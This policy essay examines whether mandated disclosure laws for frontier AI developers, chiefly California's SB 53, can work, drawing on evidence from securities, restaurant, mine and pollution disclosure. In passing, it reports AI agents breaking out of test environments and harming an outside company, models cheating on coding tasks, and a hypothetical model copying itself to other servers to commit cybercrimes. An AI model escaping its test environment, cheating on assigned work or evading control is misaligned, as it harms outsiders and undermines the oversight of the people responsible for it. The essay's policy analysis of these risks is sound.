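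Employees have a lot of leverage and would be exposed to a catastrophe like everyone else. Trout recalls that OpenAI's staff made a credible threat to leave when its board tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. They used their leverage to keep their boss, and it's uncertain whether they would use it to demand a slower release. Concern for reputation can also encourage care, but an AI disaster comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would hurt every developer, as Trout points out, so each has too little reason to protect the industry's good name. Reports that let outsiders tell careful developers from careless ones would help put the blame on the right company. Insurers could in principle charge careless developers more, although *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that regulators must first enforce standard incident reports and disclosure formats.

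A deeper reply is that nobody knows how large the externality is. The example assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster. If the true figure were 0.01 per cent, the precaution would prevent only $50 million of expected damage, and a law requiring it would waste $150 million. The precaution is worth its price only if the chance is above 0.04 per cent. A tax, a liability rule or a safety standard would all depend on an estimate of that chance, and the companies hold the best evidence for it. So even someone who thinks catastrophic risk is entirely an externality has a reason to want disclosure, because it would help show what the remedy should be. For the same reason, Ball would have governments collect information before they make other rules.

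This argument supports disclosure as an input to other decisions, but not the stronger free-market hope that informed customers and investors will make those decisions unnecessary. It should be uncomfortable for a libertarian who supports a mandate as an alternative to further regulation, since most of the ways the externality could be corrected involve a legislature or a court.

### Which harms fit which diagnosis

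In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warn against rules that don't match the harm they are supposed to reduce. "AI risk" covers harms with quite different victims, so disclosure can suit one harm but not another.

| Harm | Who is hurt | Better diagnosis | What disclosure alone can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product failure, such as bad advice or leaked records | Mostly the customer | Missing information | Help customers choose and bargain |
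| Misuse, such as an attack on a water plant | Strangers | Externality | Little, unless courts or legislators act on it |
| Loss of control, such as agents breaking out of a test | Strangers, and possibly everyone | Externality, plus facts that the developer may lack | Warn other developers and officials |

Product failure is closest to the used-car problem. Trout concludes that when the victim is a customer, market pressure already provides much of the incentive for safety that liability would, though less when customers can't see how safe a product is. Some large accidents are partly product failures. In one of his examples, a coding agent puts a bug into a major technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. The platform's operator chose the agent and could have asked for better evidence about it, but the platform's users had no say in the choice.

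A person who wants to misuse a model may prefer weak safeguards. If developers report how often their models refuse to help with hacking, a criminal can use those reports to pick the model that refuses least. Customer choice therefore can't be relied on to push developers to prevent misuse, and some customers will reward weak safeguards.

Loss of control is the hardest to classify. Trout's example of a catastrophe that hurts outsiders is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. A few months after he wrote, OpenAI's agents did something milder to Hugging Face. The harm fell on an outsider, as the externality diagnosis predicts, but OpenAI also seems to have been surprised. Better incentives would have helped only if they had led OpenAI to look harder. Shared incident reports might have helped directly, because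 Anthropic's agents had also broken out of a test environment and each company could have learned from the other.

The catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers fall mostly in the bottom two rows of the table, where information is least able to work through the market. That looks like the mismatch Guha and colleagues warn about, yet they recommend that governments first fill gaps in what they know about emerging risks, for example through adverse event reports. A disclosure law suits this problem if it aims to inform later decisions, but is a poor match if it aims to make the market price catastrophic risk by itself.

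### Evidence that would separate the diagnoses

Internal documents would be the most direct evidence of which problem is present. If investigators found that a developer had correctly estimated a danger to outsiders, had known of a cheap precaution and had released the model without it, that would point to an externality, because the company knew about the danger but lacked a motive to prevent it. If its staff had missed the danger because they were looking for risks elsewhere, missing information would be the better explanation. Bonta's investigation of OpenAI may turn up documents of either sort.

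Reported spending would also be informative. A company that responds mainly to its customers should spend more to prevent a dollar of expected harm to them than a dollar of expected harm to strangers. If the reports showed no such gap, the externality argument would be weaker than it looks in theory. The judgment-proof problem also implies that richer developers should take more care than poorer ones whose models are equally dangerous, although richer companies would also take more care to protect their famous brands.

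Researchers could start testing the missing-information view now by tracking how customers react to disclosures. Gray Swan found very large differences in how often models cheat, and cheating mostly hurts the person who assigned the task. If the view is right about product failures, the worst models should lose business or improve quickly. Researchers could then study reports that reveal a weakness that endangers only outsiders, such as poor safeguards against biological misuse. If sales and share prices barely move, and the developer fixes the weakness only after a legislator or an attorney general gets involved, the information will have led to the fix through government pressure rather than market pressure.

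## What mandated disclosure has achieved in other fields

American law requires companies to disclose their accounts, toxic emissions, safety violations and much else, and economists have studied for decades whether this works. They often struggle to tell what would have happened without a mandate, because it usually covers a whole industry at once and often comes just after a crash or a scandal. Several well-known findings have changed when researchers found a better comparison.

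### Company accounts

In 1933, after the stock market crash of 1929, Congress required companies to publish information about new securities. In 1934, it required exchange-listed companies to publish regular audited accounts and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce both sets of rules. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), the free-market economist George Stigler asked whether the rules had left investors any better off. He took large new industrial share issues from 1923–28 and from 1949–55 and followed their prices for five years. He measured them against the market average, so a figure of 80 means that the new shares had fallen 20 per cent behind the market.

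| Years after issue | Issued 1923–28, before the SEC | Issued 1949–55, under the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 |

Stigler concluded that investors had done little better under the SEC than before, and no better at all if they sold within two years. He thought the difference in returns in the third and fourth years was mostly due to companies that sold shares in 1928 and had little time to get established before the Depression.

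Stigler's first published figures contained calculation errors. The legal scholar Seligman recounts that the critics Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected them and found that the later issues did better in all five years. In Stigler's own revision, they did better in four. Some of these differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the corrected figures only weakly support the mandate.

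The spread of results changed more clearly. After one year, the standard deviation of the price figures was 43.7 for the earlier issues and 23.9 for the later ones, so fewer issues did much better or much worse than average. Stigler suspected that the SEC had kept young companies out of the market. Companies less than three years old made 38 of 53 common stock issues in 1923–27, but only 6 of 26 in 1949–54. Friend and Herman replied that investors who could see the risks had become less willing to buy risky shares. Both explanations fit the numbers, but they have opposite implications for policy.

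George Benston (1973), in *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market*, made a better comparison, between companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had published their sales before 1934 and those that had not. The law should have had more effect on the second group, but Benston found no sign that it had helped their investors. However, critics quoted in *Does Securities Regulation Matter?*, by Zhao, Li and Xu, pointed out that all 193 companies that had not published their sales had published their net income and balance sheets. The two groups may therefore not have differed much in openness.

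Zhao and his co-authors therefore built an index of overall disclosure quality and compared the worst tenth of companies with the best tenth between 1932 and 1936. The part of share volatility that general market movements don't explain fell about 10 per cent more among the poor disclosers, whose shares also became easier to trade. The difference in total volatility was smaller.

Binz and Graham (2020), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, compared the same two groups of companies as Benston, but studied how share prices moved when companies announced their earnings. Investors should react more strongly to figures they find informative. After the 1934 Act, the price reaction to an earnings surprise of similar size more than doubled at companies that had previously kept their sales secret, and hardly changed at the others.

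This is good evidence that the law made company reports more informative, although it doesn't show that investors earned more, which was Stigler's question. The 1934 Act also introduced accounting standards and much stronger enforcement, so the improvement should be credited to disclosure, standards and enforcement together. Binz and Graham found the largest increase among big companies, which faced the most scrutiny.

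### The 1964 extension

The most favourable securities study examines a 1964 US law that extended the disclosure rules to larger companies whose shares traded "over the counter", outside the main exchanges. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) summarised their results in *Regulation*, a magazine published by the libertarian Cato Institute. They compared these companies with similar ones on the exchanges, which already followed the rules. Between January 1963 and November 1965, companies that had to start making all four required kinds of disclosure outperformed the comparison group by 11.5 to 22.1 per cent. This gain was worth $3.2 billion to $6.2 billion (in 2005 dollars) to their shareholders.

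Other things could have lifted these shares over nearly three years, so the economists also looked at the ten weeks for each company when investors learned that it had complied. The shares gained about 3.5 per cent more than expected in those weeks. Because the weeks differed from company to company, a general boom in such shares is unlikely to explain the gain.

Battalio, Hatch and Loughran (2011) doubted the earlier findings in *Who benefited from the disclosure mandates of the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments?* They found that most of the companies in the earlier research had already been giving investors financial information. They also reasoned that if the law had made over-the-counter companies more transparent, share prices should have reacted less when one of them announced a move to the New York Stock Exchange, but the reaction didn't change.

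This challenge is serious, but it does not explain why shareholders gained. The 1964 law also required companies to report insiders' share dealings and to tell shareholders about executive pay before votes. No over-the-counter company had previously had to do either. Most of the companies in the ten-week test were already filing accounts with the SEC, so only these two duties were new to them. The gains may have come less from better accounts than from making it harder for managers to enrich themselves. Greenstone and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, and they acknowledge that shareholders' gains could have been managers' losses, with no benefit to society overall.

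Small companies can fare much worse. In 1999, a new rule required companies quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, a market for small firms, to file with the SEC or leave. *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) found that more than 2,600 companies, 76 per cent of that market, moved to a less regulated one where their shares were harder to trade. Companies that had already been filing benefited. These findings support Perault's warning about fixed costs and the choice in SB 53 to reserve most duties for large developers.

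### Restaurants, mines and factories

Safety disclosures are a closer precedent for frontier AI laws than company accounts, which investors read to protect their own money. A well-known example is the letter grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County have displayed in their windows since 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that after the grades were introduced, inspection scores rose, diners paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California.

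Advocates of disclosure cited the 20 per cent figure for years. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined it with more data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before Los Angeles introduced the grades. Illness then returned to normal in Los Angeles, but it fell just as much in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner, but there is no longer evidence that they kept people out of hospital.

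Evaluators of AI laws could easily make the same mistake. If a legislature acts after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better whatever the law requires.

Mine safety provides stronger evidence. Since 2010, American companies that file with the SEC have had to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners don't file with the SEC. Safety citations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9 per cent. Drawing shareholders' attention to the records seems to have been enough to make managers take more care.

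Publicity can also influence companies that aren't named. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a set amount. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compares the areas around workplaces fined just above and just below the cut-off. Both groups had committed similar violations, but only those above it got a press release. After a press release, other workplaces nearby in the same industry complied better and had fewer injuries. The regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement in compliance. Johnson's evidence suggests employers feared how their workers would react.

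This result is the most encouraging for anyone who wants a cheap alternative to heavier regulation. But in both the mines and the workplaces, a government inspector had visited the site and recorded the violation. Neither study shows what would happen if employers described their own safety procedures, which is closer to what SB 53 requires.

### Better numbers without better performance

A company can also improve its reported results without improving its work. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, who each have a 1 per cent chance of dying, and 20 very sick ones, who each have a 10 per cent chance. The surgeon can cut the average death rate from 2.8 per cent to 1 per cent by turning away the 20 very sick patients, without operating any better. Both states adjusted their figures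 for how ill patients were, but a surgeon may notice warning signs that the formula leaves out.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these two states with patients elsewhere and found that surgeons and hospitals did avoid sicker patients. The report cards also helped match patients to suitable hospitals, but overall, costs rose and sicker patients did worse. The economists concluded that the report cards had been harmful, at least in the short run. Later research on New York was more favorable. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Mary Beth Landrum, 2004) found that hospitals named as having high death rates lost patients and then improved.

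An AI developer could avoid hard tests, much as a health care provider might avoid sick patients. It could also train a model to do well on the published test without making it safer in other situations.

The Toxics Release Inventory shows how hard it can be to tell real improvement from better reporting. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report how much of each listed chemical they release, but the law doesn't require them to release less. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the first published data lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the data were published. Over the next decade or so, reported releases fell by nearly half, and supporters gave disclosure much of the credit.

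Some of the fall may not have been real. Factories mostly estimate their releases, and they have to report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount. Lori Bennear's *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) calculates that up to 40 per cent of the decline in Massachusetts could be due to factories dropping below this threshold. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) compares company reports with readings from government air monitors, which did not show the large drops that companies had reported for lead and nitric acid. Other environmental rules also became stricter during these years. Disclosure probably reduced pollution, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

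### Two views of why disclosure fails

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think such disappointments are normal. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, they argue that disclosure depends on too many people doing difficult things well. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it clearly, and the public must read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Most people don't want to study a mortgage or a medical procedure in that much detail, and each new form competes with all the others for their attention.

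They also explain why lawmakers keep passing such laws. Disclosure seems cheap, offends few people and lets politicians respond to a problem without banning anything. If it doesn't work, they can require more of it. A useless mandate can do harm by taking the place of a rule that would have worked.

Disclosure can even worsen behaviour. *The Limits of Transparency* (2011), by George Loewenstein, Daylian Cain and Sunita Sah, reviews experiments in which advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest felt freer to give biased advice. The people they advised found it awkward to reject the advice because doing so would look like an accusation. A developer that has published a warning about its model might likewise feel that it has done its duty.

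Ben-Shahar and Schneider are mainly concerned with ordinary people making unfamiliar choices. Few members of the public will ever read safety frameworks, but supporters of frontier AI laws are relying on researchers, journalists, rival developers and officials to do so. The critique therefore applies less to SB 53 than to a mortgage form, although its points about lawmakers apply fully.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied successes and failures and concluded that disclosure works when it becomes part of people's routines. Users have to get the information when they are making a decision, in a form they can use quickly, and their choices have to matter enough to the company that it notices and responds. A grade in a restaurant window meets these conditions well, because diners see it at the door and the owner sees them walk away. Fung, Graham and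 Weil treated the Los Angeles grades as a leading success, but Ho and his co-authors later overturned the hospital finding. Their account of how diners and owners respond may still be right, but the best evidence that the grades improved health no longer holds.

### The California Report's historical cases

The experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 used historical cases rather than statistics. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) examine tobacco, energy and the early internet, and conclude that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. They say they aren't accusing AI companies of having the same motives as tobacco or oil companies.

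Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while publicly emphasising doubt. The first federal warning, in 1966, was a single line that read smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for it to avoid stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones that a South Dakota bill would have put on every packet. The weak federal rule also overrode tougher state efforts, and the same could happen under Ball's trade of federal disclosure for preemption. Lawsuits eventually exposed the companies' files, and in a 1998 settlement they agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

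It is harder to say what a disclosure mandate would have changed. Outside scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, and the US Surgeon General did so officially in 1964, so smokers could learn that cigarettes were dangerous without seeing the companies' files. Publishing the files would mainly have stopped the companies from pretending to disagree with the evidence. That might have saved many lives, but any estimate of how many would be a guess.

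The oil industry's case is similar. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, predicted a 25 per cent rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide by 2000 and warned of melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. But Bommasani and colleagues note that academics were reaching the same conclusions independently. Climate change is also an externality, so disclosing the industry's research could have helped to pass a carbon tax but couldn't have replaced one.

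In the internet's case, officials had the information and didn't use it. Researchers had been warning about weak computer security since the 1970s. In 1988, a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. The student was convicted, but the weaknesses remained, and they became much more expensive to fix once businesses had built on them.

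The report also gives pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as examples of successful regulation. None of them is mainly a disclosure rule. Pesticide makers submit toxicity studies, but regulators then decide how people may use the product. Building codes set requirements such as the height of a stair. The federal government began requiring seat belts in new cars in 1968, and they have since saved an estimated 8,900 or more lives a year. These cases show that an industry can prosper under safety rules, which helps answer a general fear of regulation, but they don't show that publishing information would have been enough.

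### How frontier AI disclosures measure up

The successful mandates all produce a simple measure for comparing companies. Someone outside the company checks the measure, and it reaches people who can penalize the company for a bad result. The disclosures required by SB 53 meet these conditions unevenly.

| Disclosure | Simple? | Comparable between companies? | Checked? | Who can act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
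| Safety framework | No, a policy covering ten subjects | Partly; same subjects, but companies set their own thresholds | Only if the attorney general investigates | Attorney general, legislators |
| Transparency report | Partly, where it gives test scores | Rarely; companies choose their own tests | Outsiders can repeat some tests on released models | Customers, legislators |
| Incident report | Yes, it describes one event | Yes, one legal definition | No routine check | State officials; the public gets only yearly totals |
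| Summary of risks from internal use | No | No | No routine check | State officials |

Incident reports do best on the first two conditions. A count of serious incidents would be about as easy to understand as a mine's injury record. But California keeps individual reports confidential, so a company's customers and workers can't react to them. The workplace press releases seem to have been effective because workers reacted to them. A legislature could publish the company's name and a short description after the weakness behind the incident was fixed.

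A simple measure can mislead if readers have nothing to compare it with. Guha and colleagues discuss a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which students with little scientific training used chatbots for an hour and identified four possible pandemic pathogens. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because Guha and his co-authors got substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. In their transparency reports, developers should therefore state how much a model adds to what a person could find without it, which is harder to measure and explain than whether the model answered the question.

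Common tests like Gray Swan's would make companies easier to compare, but would also give developers a stronger reason to game the results, as the surgeons did. A government that wrote a standard test into law would have to keep the questions private and keep changing them, so it would need staff who understand the models.

Mandated disclosures need to be checked, but often they are not. In 1994, congressional auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 food labels would depend largely on the food industry, because federal agencies had given up random sampling. Government bodies are no more reliable when they report on themselves. After a 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, at most half of the agencies known to have such uses did so, according to Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho (2023) in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*.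 Guha and colleagues argue that a disclosure law works only if officials have the expertise to identify the relevant information and verify it. The need for that expertise makes disclosure a less light-touch option than it first appears.

The last condition is the hardest to meet for catastrophic risk. A diner can choose another restaurant, and a miner may be able to find another employer. Bommasani and colleagues point out that individuals can't opt out of AI's effects on society once the systems are in wide use. Someone who reads that a developer has weak safeguards against biological weapons can stop buying its products but remains just as exposed to an epidemic.

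### When the disaster has never happened

Safety is also easier to measure in mines and restaurants because things go wrong in them often. A mine that halves its injuries can show this within a few years, but catastrophes are too rare for an AI developer to do the same. Suppose a careless developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful developer has a 0.1 per cent chance. The careless one still has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99 per cent for the careful one. If an investor initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either, ten years without a catastrophe should raise the investor's estimate of the chance that it is careful only from 50 to 52 per cent.

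Researchers would also struggle to measure whether SB 53 was working. Greenstone and colleagues had data on almost 1,200 over-the-counter securities, but SB 53 applies in full to perhaps five to eight companies, nearly all of which would have published something anyway. Even if it reduced serious incidents by 11 per cent, the same percentage by which the mine-safety rule reduced citations, researchers could not distinguish the change from chance.

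One answer is to use evidence that doesn't depend on a disaster. Bommasani and colleagues observe that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They recommend simulations and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system fail. Climate models predicted global warming decades before most of the damage, and scientists could check those models against physics and past temperatures. Researchers have much less to check against when they estimate how likely an AI model is to escape control, so reports based on these estimates deserve less confidence than an oil company's climate projections did.

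Another answer is to count near misses, such as an agent that breaks out of its test environment but does little damage. These are common enough to compare, and SB 53 would collect more of them if two of its four incident categories didn't require death or bodily injury. But small failures and large ones can have different causes. In April 2010, executives visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without an accident serious enough to make anyone miss a day of work. The rig exploded that evening, killing 11 people. Its safety record mostly reflected accidents like slips and falls, and gave little information about the pressure in the well. Similarly, a fall in the number of AI agents that cheat on coding tasks could reveal little about whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

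## Trade secrets, national security and compelled speech

A detailed account of how an AI agent broke out of its test environment would help other developers prevent the same failure, but it would also help anyone trying to cause it. Most supporters of disclosure therefore accept that companies should keep some things secret. Many libertarians go further and object that a company owns its secrets and has a right not to speak, even if publishing them might do good.

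### How publishing can do harm

A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars finding a better way to train models, and a rival that reads about the method can use it for almost nothing. If the law forced companies to publish their methods, they would have less reason to look for new ones. Safety could suffer too, because a leading developer whose rivals are catching up has less time to test its models before release.

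Foreign governments can read the same documents. If a company reports that its model finds unknown flaws in widely used software, a hostile state learns that such a system is worth building or stealing. A description of how the company guards its model weights might help that state steal them. Criminals would be more interested in weaknesses, such as a prompt that bypasses a model's biological safeguards. Anyone could use that prompt until the developer fixed the problem.

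A duty to publish can also discourage a company from testing for flaws. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw. Finding the flaw early would save the developer $30 million, so the test is worth $3 million on average and the developer runs it. Now suppose the developer must publish any flaw immediately and would lose $50 million in business as a result. Finding one would leave it $20 million worse off, so it skips the test. If it could fix the flaw before publishing, and then lost only $10 million, it would run the test.

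### Which disclosures cost most

The table lists disclosures roughly from the least to the most costly to publish.

| Disclosure | What it could give away | Cost of publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a model | Almost nothing | Negligible |
| Model specification | Hints for people trying to get around the model's rules | Low |
| Safety framework | General security practices | Low, unless it describes particular defences |
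| Test results | What the model can do and where its safeguards are weak | Moderate; may discourage testing |
| Training-data summary | Sources that rivals could use; evidence for copyright lawsuits | Moderate; depends on the detail |
| Incident report | A weakness that attackers could exploit | High until the developer fixes it, then usually low |
| Evidence about unreleased models and the speed of research | The developer's strategy and its lead over rivals | High until rivals catch up |
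| Training methods | The means of building a similar model | Highest, and impossible to undo |

None of the three state frontier laws requires a company to publish its training methods. The least harmful disclosures, such as a list of supported languages, are also the least useful for judging catastrophic risk. Incident reports seem to offer the best balance of benefit and harm, because most of the danger in publishing one ends when the developer fixes the weakness, but other companies can still learn from it. Evidence about unreleased models is harder to deal with, because it is most useful to the public when it is also most useful to rivals.

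### Ways to disclose less

Ball and Kokotajlo wanted companies to announce a major new capability without revealing how they had achieved it. This protects the method, but rivals still learn that the capability is achievable. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it kept most details of the training secret, but DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model four months later. DeepSeek may already have been close, so nobody outside the company can say how much the announcement helped.

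Delay works well for weaknesses that a developer can fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. But a developer can't recall stolen model weights or repair every copy of a model that people have downloaded. Delay also works poorly when the public needs to know how fast AI is improving. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that if a model helps build its successor, oversight has to happen in the period before the public hears about it.

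A company can instead report confidentially to the government, but customers and investors would not see the information. A government archive of AI weaknesses would also be an attractive target for spies. In 2015, the US government discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. Winter and Bullock are therefore right to question whether most states can keep such material safe. Libertarians may also worry that officials would know more about a powerful technology than the citizens they govern.

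SB 53 limits the damage from a leak by requiring little detail in incident reports. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the state's reporting form must cover the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. This would tell an attacker little, but it would also teach little to an engineer at another company. The attorney general or the emergency office may share reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to secrecy and security.

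Anonymous summaries work best when many people report. American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential safety reports to a NASA-run system since 1976, and the system receives so many that a published report rarely identifies anyone. SB 53 covers so few companies that if California's yearly summary mentioned one incident involving escaped agents, many readers would guess which company's they were. A summary vague enough to prevent this might not be useful to anyone.

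### What companies may redact

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

The developer decides which redactions are necessary, at least at first. Nobody in the state government routinely compares the published version with the original, although the five-year rule means that an investigator should be able to request the original later. The developer must also explain its redactions, but it can leave out any part of the explanation that it thinks would itself reveal a secret.

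Illinois allows redactions on the same grounds, as DLA Piper (2026) explains, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same duties to justify them and keep the originals. New York's rule is very similar, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main difference in Illinois is the yearly audit. Because the auditor sees the unredacted documents, one outsider could notice if a company used a claim of secrecy to hide bad news.

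DLA Piper says that a developer may redact the auditor's report before sending it to the Illinois attorney general and emergency agency, so the officials who enforce the law may see no more of the report than the public does. A legislature could fix this by requiring developers to give the attorney general the full report in confidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026, a voluntary assessment showed how much a company might want to redact. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa says that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers.

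Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They also estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up by October.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that the company let it share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this confidential information could speed up other AI developers. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR noted that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

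Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a serious one, because if AI is making research much faster, a document explaining how could also speed up every competitor, including careless ones. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR was able to publish criticism of the company, which counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour.

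Some of this criticism concerned Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report would have had little idea that the company was so close to this threshold.

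A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full assessment. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused for Anthropic on 4 December, calling the information highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He gave Anthropic until 11 December to provide a copy.

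Byrne's distinction is good, but he may have trouble using the report if he gets it. A committee that has read secret evidence can question witnesses more effectively, but it can't show voters why it reached its conclusions. The public would then have to trust the committee as well as METR.

In the assessment, METR still had the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. State redaction rules don't require this kind of disclosure. SB 53 requires a company only to describe and justify a redaction, so a reader might not know whether the missing passage was a minor detail or the basis for the whole conclusion. A trusted outsider can also help readers judge what is missing. In an earlier review, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's February report on the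 risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then summarised the company's argument and its redactions for readers of the public version.

### Trade secrets as property

A trade secret is an unusual kind of property because publication destroys it. A farmer who loses half a field to the state still has the other half, but a company has nothing left to protect once its secret appears on a government website. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and libertarians tend to read this protection broadly.

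The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides, and objected when Congress allowed the agency to disclose some of the data and use them to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, but that whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the law promised when the company submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so Monsanto could have a claim for data submitted in those years. It had no such claim for data submitted after 1978, because it knew the agency might disclose them and chose to submit them anyway in return for permission to sell its products. The Court also said that Monsanto should seek compensation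 rather than an order blocking disclosure.

If California published old incident reports that it now keeps confidential, a company whose trade secrets were in them could argue that it had relied on the state's promise of secrecy. A law that covered only future reports would be much safer legally.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) went further in protecting companies. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to tell the state what they added to each brand of cigarette, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce risks to public health. A federal appeals court struck the law down as an unconstitutional taking. The recipes were valuable secrets, and letting the companies keep selling cigarettes in Massachusetts was not a fair exchange for them.

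Under the two cases, a disclosure mandate may be easier to attack as a taking than a licensing law, which is awkward for market-oriented supporters of disclosure because the mandate is the lighter regulation. A licensing law gives a company official permission to sell in return for its data, as the pesticide law did, while a disclosure mandate gives it nothing in return because it never needed permission. In practice, redaction removes most of the problem, since a company that is allowed to black out its trade secrets loses little property.

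A libertarian can also distinguish between disclosing a danger and disclosing how the dangerous thing is made. Many libertarians would agree that a man who stores dynamite in his cellar should warn his neighbors, because he is exposing them to a risk they never accepted, but he would not have to tell them how to make dynamite. On this view, a developer might owe strangers an account of what its model could do to them, but not of how it trained the model.

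### The right not to speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How strictly courts review such laws depends on the kind of speech. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and most laws fail. Intermediate scrutiny, which courts often apply to commercial speech such as advertising, is easier to satisfy. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court set a more lenient test for some factual disclosures.

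Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. It reasoned that an advertiser has little interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of his own services. The requirement only had to be reasonably related to preventing deception, without being unjustified or unduly burdensome.

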